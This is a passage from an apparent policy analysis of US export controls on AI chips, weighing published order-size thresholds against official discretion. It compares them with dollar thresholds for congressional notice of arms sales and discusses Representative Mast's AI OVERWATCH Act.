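A public limit can still be badly chosen. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the approach in the AI Diffusion Rule "poorly calibrated" and uninformed by market realities. Its members could make that criticism in detail because the figures were public, but they could not similarly challenge the size at which officials were delaying Gulf orders.

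Equal treatment is another reason to publish a limit. Kessler reportedly told companies to call him about delayed licences, which favours those that can reach an under secretary. Senator Warren raised a related concern about MGX, which BIS promised favourable review without giving a reason. A published limit would help small applicants hold officials to the same standard, but it wouldn't prevent favouritism by itself. For example, the July 2026 list for the Emirates is public, and it names the companies that get special treatment.

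A published minimum would save reviewers' time, which is the strongest practical argument for having one. The Malaysian university's eight-chip server, if it used H100s, would have an aggregate TPP of about 127,000. That is 0.5% of what the low-performance exception would have allowed in a year, yet BIS has to review the order.

The two cases are partly compatible, because BIS could publish a limit for small orders and keep discretion over large ones. Orders below the limit would get an exemption or a quick answer, though the EAR would still require a licence if the exporter knew of a forbidden end use. For orders above the limit, BIS would examine the buyer, the site and the security. A buyer just over the limit would at least know to apply early.

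### Dollar thresholds for arms sales

The United States already uses published size thresholds for arms exports, mostly in dollars. The president must formally notify Congress 30 days before concluding a government-to-government sale of major defence equipment worth $14 million or more, or of other defence articles or services worth $50 million or more, according to Defense-Aerospace's *Arms Sales* (2024). The Congressional Research Service's *Transfer of Defense Articles* gives higher thresholds of $25 million and $100 million, with 15 days' notice, for NATO members and five other allies, including Japan and Israel. A separate threshold of $1 million applies to licences for certain firearms.

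If a GB300 costs $50,000, $50 million would buy 1,000 of them, the same as the lowest limit in the March 2026 draft. If an H200 costs $30,000, the same amount would buy about 1,670, or 26.4 million TPP, very close to the yearly limit in the AI Diffusion Rule. These matches are coincidental, but they suggest that a dollar threshold for AI chips could be set at a plausible level.

The amount of computing power that a dollar threshold covers would also change as chips changed. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that launch prices for Nvidia's best chips rose by 22.7% a year, much more slowly than the chips' speed. If both trends continued, $50 million would buy about 19% fewer of the best chips each year but 37% more computing power. Discounts and bundled services would make the value of an order harder to verify than its TPP.

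Arms buyers can split orders too. In February 2026 the government notified Congress of a $200 million sale to Britain after six extra communication terminals took an existing deal over the limit, according to PolicyRisk's *Arms Sales Notification* (2026). The notice covered the whole package, not just the addition. H.R. 3138, a bill introduced in 2025, would ban federal employees from helping to structure deals to avoid notifying Congress. State Department employees who did so would lose their jobs and face a $100,000 fine, according to Congress.wiki's summary. The bill would also raise many of the limits, for example from $50 million to $83 million. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, opposes higher limits because Congress would see fewer risky sales in advance.

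Crossing an arms-sales threshold triggers notice to Congress but doesn't create a presumption that the sale is too dangerous. Congress can block the sale by joint resolution, but the Congressional Research Service reports that Congress has never stopped one this way. Members have more influence before the formal notice. The State Department generally delays that notice if a member places a hold during an earlier, confidential review, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Sales*. The published 30 days can therefore understate the wait, much as the 90-day limit does for chip licences.

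#### The AI OVERWATCH Act

Representative Brian Mast's AI OVERWATCH Act, introduced in December 2025, would apply this kind of review to AI chips. Congress would have 30 days to review proposed exports to China, Russia, Iran and three other countries, and could block them by joint resolution. The House Foreign Affairs Committee has approved the bill, but it does not appear to have become law.

The bill copies the notice procedure for arms sales but omits the dollar threshold. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025) reported that the draft covered any processor at least as capable as Nvidia's H20. BYD's order of 4,000 chips and Tencent's of 150,000 would both have required notice. A $50 million threshold would have exempted smaller orders but neither of these, because even BYD's would have cost about $120 million at $30,000 per chip.

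Early notice would probably have mattered more than the power to block a sale. With it, Congress could have questioned the Commerce Department about New Matrix before BIS approved the company's role. Instead, Mast publicised the company months later. But the bill would not have applied to G42 or Humain, because the Emirates and Saudi Arabia are not among the six countries.

Lawfare described the bill as a bipartisan effort that the national security establishment praised and the White House's AI adviser criticised. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner, *Say no to veto*, argued that a congressional veto would help Beijing promote domestic chips and worry American allies. FDD Action's *S. 4456, AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) explains that the Senate version, introduced by April 2026, would also speed up exports to allies and partners for trusted American companies. That might ease the allies'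 worries. It might help Microsoft equip a site in Saudi Arabia, but not necessarily a Saudi company buying the same chips for itself.
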